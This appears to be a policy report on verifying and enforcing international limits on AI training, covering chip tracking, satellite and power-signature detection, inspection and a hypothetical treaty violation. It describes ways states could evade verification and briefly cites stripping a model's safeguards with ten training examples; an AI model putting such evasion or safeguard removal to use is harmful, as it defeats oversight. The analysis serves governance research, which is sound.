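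The two governments put the incident channel in writing, but not the promise to keep humans in military decisions, which is harder to keep. The channel is mostly a way to coordinate, and it may work without any penalty because neither government wants a war caused by a misunderstanding. But keeping humans in military decisions could put an army at a serious disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. An army that waits for a human could lose that advantage to one that doesn't, and neither side can check what the other does in a battle.

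Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though in Shenzhen he also said that "we have to watch it". China's stated objection is narrower. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries, a clear reference to American chip controls. The initiative also supports talks on a UN institution for AI, but China didn't sign the September call that proposed exploring one.

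### From promises to law

Voluntary commitments have been more useful as preparation for other measures than as limits. The March assessment gave Charnock and colleagues a working example to base their recommendations on. When companies publish test results in the same format, others can compare their models. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks the UN could achieve most by detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. That seems realistic, although companies have less reason to report their own embarrassing incidents than a rival's.

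Lawmakers have also built on the companies' frameworks, much as the NIH turned the Asilomar guidelines into conditions for funding. In California, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to a million dollars for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what counts as one. In the European Union, makers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they meet their legal duties by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

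The fines differ greatly in size, but who writes the rules matters at least as much. A Californian developer writes its own framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days. It can therefore avoid a fine by removing an expensive commitment before breaking it. A company that sells its models in the European Union can also revise its framework, but it must still meet the duties set by law.

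## Whether an AI agreement could be checked and enforced

An agreement between the leading AI states would last only if each could find out what the other was doing and respond.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are used as their owners claim and that no undeclared ones exist. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worse, so excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the state can hide others.

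### Chip production and sales

The supply of new chips is the easiest thing to track. TSMC makes the chips and does most of the advanced packaging, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory the chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, members of the agreement could halt production. The paper does not address the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be large.

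Tracking new chips doesn't find those already sold. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million chips untraced.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. That sum would buy about 5,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen, and training on that many chips would exceed the MIRI draft's limit in a few days.

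With a register of AI chips, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, because no new ones could be hidden. Until a register exists, the number of chips they would have to look for keeps growing.

### Power and location

Large data centres are hard to hide because they give off so much heat. The times in the table follow from the MIRI draft's estimate that sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and from the assumption that larger clusters are equally efficient.

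| H100s or equivalent | Power | Appearance from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on a fairly small building | About a day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |

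Satellites can find most sites of the largest size in the table, and using them requires no permission from the country being observed. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are useful over much the same range of sizes. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. But a container of 100 chips would be hard to pick out, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

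These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government might put its chips underground or inside a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. A developer can also spread one training run over many sites. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), methods that need little communication between sites can make the work at each site look like ordinary computing.

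Satellites could help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations but would be nearly useless for a limit of 10²⁴. MIRI's draft agreement requires members to declare any cluster larger than sixteen H100s, which together use about as much power as two electric cars charging at home. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informers to find clusters that small.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre need to know whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving a permitted one to customers. In one method, the operator saves its code, data and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors then rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match.

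Inspectors also have to account for all the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If the declared jobs used 5 million, the other 2.2 million would be enough for a secret run of nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, so they need proof that the chips were idle during those hours.

Power use might provide some of that proof. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia chip ten million times a second. They could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to their detector. When they disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, an improved detector still caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time.

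False alarms are harder to avoid than missed training runs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes simulations in which five other kinds of work all registered as training. One of them copied training's pattern of computing and communicating but produced no model. An operator accused of breaking the limit could therefore claim to have been doing other work, and power readings alone couldn't disprove it.

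Chips could also keep secure logs of their own activity. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error, but today's chips may not be secure enough, and a government would have to trust the foreign company that designed them. The researchers expect states to be able to get around both built-in features and attached monitoring devices until there is much more research.

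Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access by inspectors can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. The START treaty of 1991 is a precedent. Wasil and colleagues describe how its inspectors stayed at certain missile sites day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The crudest option is to switch the chips off, since it is far easier to confirm that a data centre is off than to find out what it is computing. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a limit, though much harder to agree on.

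### Staff and whistle-blowers

Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistle-blower programmes the most readily available methods, because they need no new technology. How well they would work is unclear, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 per cent, but if only 20 know, it is 18 per cent. A large data centre needs builders, electricians and cooling engineers as well as researchers, so inspectors are more likely to receive a report about a large site, which satellites can also detect. The chances are not independent, though, because a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the rest.

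*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests anonymous reporting channels, sting operations, and public declarations by world leaders that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. It also notes that scientists haven't shown lie detectors to be a reliable way to screen staff.

Informers may also come forward too late. The scientist who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme defected fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

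### Whether software can be controlled like uranium

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology, whose arguments Hatz reviews, point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful for almost everything. The usual reply is that large training runs need scarce chips, which inspectors can count much as they count uranium.

That reply holds for training but not for what happens afterwards. A finished model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. Changing a model can also be cheap. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. An agreement based on chips could limit who builds the most capable models, but it couldn't recall one that had leaked.

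Past uranium work is also easier to investigate than past chip use. Inspectors in Iran found traces of uranium at sites where work had stopped years earlier, but a chip holds no comparable evidence unless its designers made it keep a log. Research that makes training cheaper is even harder to detect because it needs relatively few chips.

### Inspection that reveals too much

A state may refuse to admit inspectors even if inspection would work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main reason states arm at great cost when an agreement would leave both sides better off. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the other side would gain by using the information to attack or outbuild the inspected state.

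In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent. At a civilian reactor, inspectors might reach 90 per cent before they learned anything dangerous, so any level between 60 and 90 would suit both sides. At a missile base, they might learn something dangerous at 40 per cent, so no level of inspection would be both convincing and safe. If inspection revealed only whether the state was complying, the model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

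Iraq had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that agency, because it had hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he also had reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took his refusal as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

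Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspections revealed. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Its negotiators settled for less access and a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one.

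Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on the reasons governments gave, and a government that intends to cheat will also say it is protecting its secrets. The evidence on Iraq is better because it includes recordings of Saddam's private meetings. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but this figure does not show how much of that spending better inspection would have prevented.

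For AI, the most sensitive secret is the model itself. An inspector can't take a warhead away, but one with full access to a model's weights could copy them onto a portable drive. Baker and colleagues propose testing models on secured computers that both sides have vetted, so that inspectors learn the result without getting the weights. The missile sensor works on the same principle, but a hidden flaw in these computers would be harder to find and could expose the whole model.

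Military data centres are harder to inspect, because inspectors may learn what a country's armed forces are working on, and even a list of locations is useful to an attacker. But if inspectors can't enter them, a government that wants to cheat will put its forbidden training run in one. An agreement could exempt small military clusters, since many specialised systems need few chips, but large clusters would have to be open to some form of inspection. A neutral inspectorate would help only if both governments believed it couldn't be bribed or infiltrated.

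*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further difficulty: states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. When the same chips serve both, inspectors have to look more closely to tell the uses apart, which reveals more secrets.

### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Any limit on computation also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally good models with less. The table starts from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

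| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

The right-hand column shows roughly how long satellites would stay useful for detecting violations. When 10²⁴ operations are enough, a violator needs only one container of chips and four months to do what once took 10,000 chips and a set of cooling towers.

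Nobody knows which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on the size of the model. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, but for very small models the gain might be only twentyfold, or 1.35 times a year. Most of the measured gain came from one design change, the switch to the transformer, which today's language models are built on. If progress comes in jumps like that, a treaty that lowered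 its limit by a fixed amount each year would be too strict for a while and then suddenly far too loose.

The alternative is to let somebody revise the limit. In the European Union, the Commission can change the threshold in the AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering a limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. That is sensible, but each reduction would bring more companies under the rules, so a state whose companies were about to be covered would have a reason to delay it. If every member had to agree, the limit would probably lag well behind the technology.

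A high starting limit, such as the 10²⁷ operations in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list, interferes with fewer people and is easier to check at first. But it may miss a model that becomes dangerous through extra computation after training, for example by working longer on each answer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also enforce limits on each other without any institution. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the great powers may soon be in a position they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In that position, each state would be deterred from seeking dominance through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a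 last resort, by bombing the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. They say states already have the means and motive to make such threats, and that it is better to make the resulting standoff stable. One big advantage of the idea over the treaties discussed so far is that it needs no vote and works against a state with a veto.

Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects also requires conditions that may not hold. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, each side must know which activities would provoke an attack, be able to detect them, and believe that the other is able and willing to act. AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. A government seems unlikely to keep its most important project at that level of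 security for long.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once projects can resist hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile strike, which makes the standoff dangerously unstable. Spreading training over many sites would give an attacker more targets and less certainty of having hit the right ones.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, based on its own judgement that a rival's project was about to become too dangerous. That judgement might be wrong, and the rival would have an incentive to hide its progress. Sabotage can also destroy the means of checking what a rival is doing, as the strikes on Iran did.

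An agreement could make such a standoff safer by stating exactly what is forbidden and giving each side a way to ask questions before it acts. But a register of data centres that reassures a rival would also give it the locations of potential targets.

### One violation under three designs

Suppose two leading states, A and B, have agreed that nobody will train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A's army secretly puts 20,000 H100 chips on a military base and starts a training run at three times the limit, which will take about six months. After two months, B's satellites photograph new cooling equipment at the base, a chip dealer turns out to be missing 20,000 chips, and a technician tells a foreign diplomat what the site is for.

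Under a compulsory body, inspectors ask within days to enter the base. A refuses, saying it holds military secrets. A well-written treaty would count the refusal as a violation, so the body wouldn't need to prove what the chips are doing. If no member has a veto, the body could reach a decision by the third month. In the MIRI draft, A could block both the inspection and the finding.

The body could then order members to stop selling chips to A and tell A to close its declared data centres, where inspectors could check whether it obeyed. Neither order would shut down the 20,000 chips on the base, and A could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. A government that wanted only a modest advantage would probably stop the run and call it a misunderstanding, because continuing would risk its whole civilian AI industry. One that expected a decisive lead would try to hold out for three more months.

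Under a club, the chip register would be the best clue that country A was breaking the agreement. Certifying A's national laws doesn't help if those laws don't apply to its army. Each supplier government would decide for itself whether to stop supplying A with chips. That could take months of consultation, during which the chips already on the base would keep working.

Members would also struggle to penalise either of today's leading states, because members depend on the United States and already withhold the most advanced chips from China. A would probably finish the run and then negotiate its return to the club from a stronger position.

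**Under a voluntary pledge**, nobody has a duty to investigate. Outside evaluators at A's companies wouldn't know about the army's project. B could publish its photographs, but might keep quiet to protect the technician. A could reply that its pledge covered only commercial models. A's reputation would suffer some damage, and B would probably start a large run of its own within weeks. A has a reason to cheat in secret rather than withdraw because it wants to avoid that response from B.

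Under all three designs, B has to decide whether to accept the violation, race or try to sabotage the base. The compulsory body helps B by giving it a finding that other governments are more likely to believe, perhaps with three months left to act on it. It could also clear A if the base turned out to hold an ordinary data centre. Under a pledge, B might race or attack because of a mistake that nobody had the authority to correct.

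The result would be different if the violator were a middle-sized country that bought its chips abroad. Both the compulsory body and the club could threaten it with losses it couldn't easily bear, and neither A nor B would have much reason to protect it. But if the limit were 10²⁴ operations and the country used a single container of chips, probably none of the three designs would detect the run unless somebody talked.
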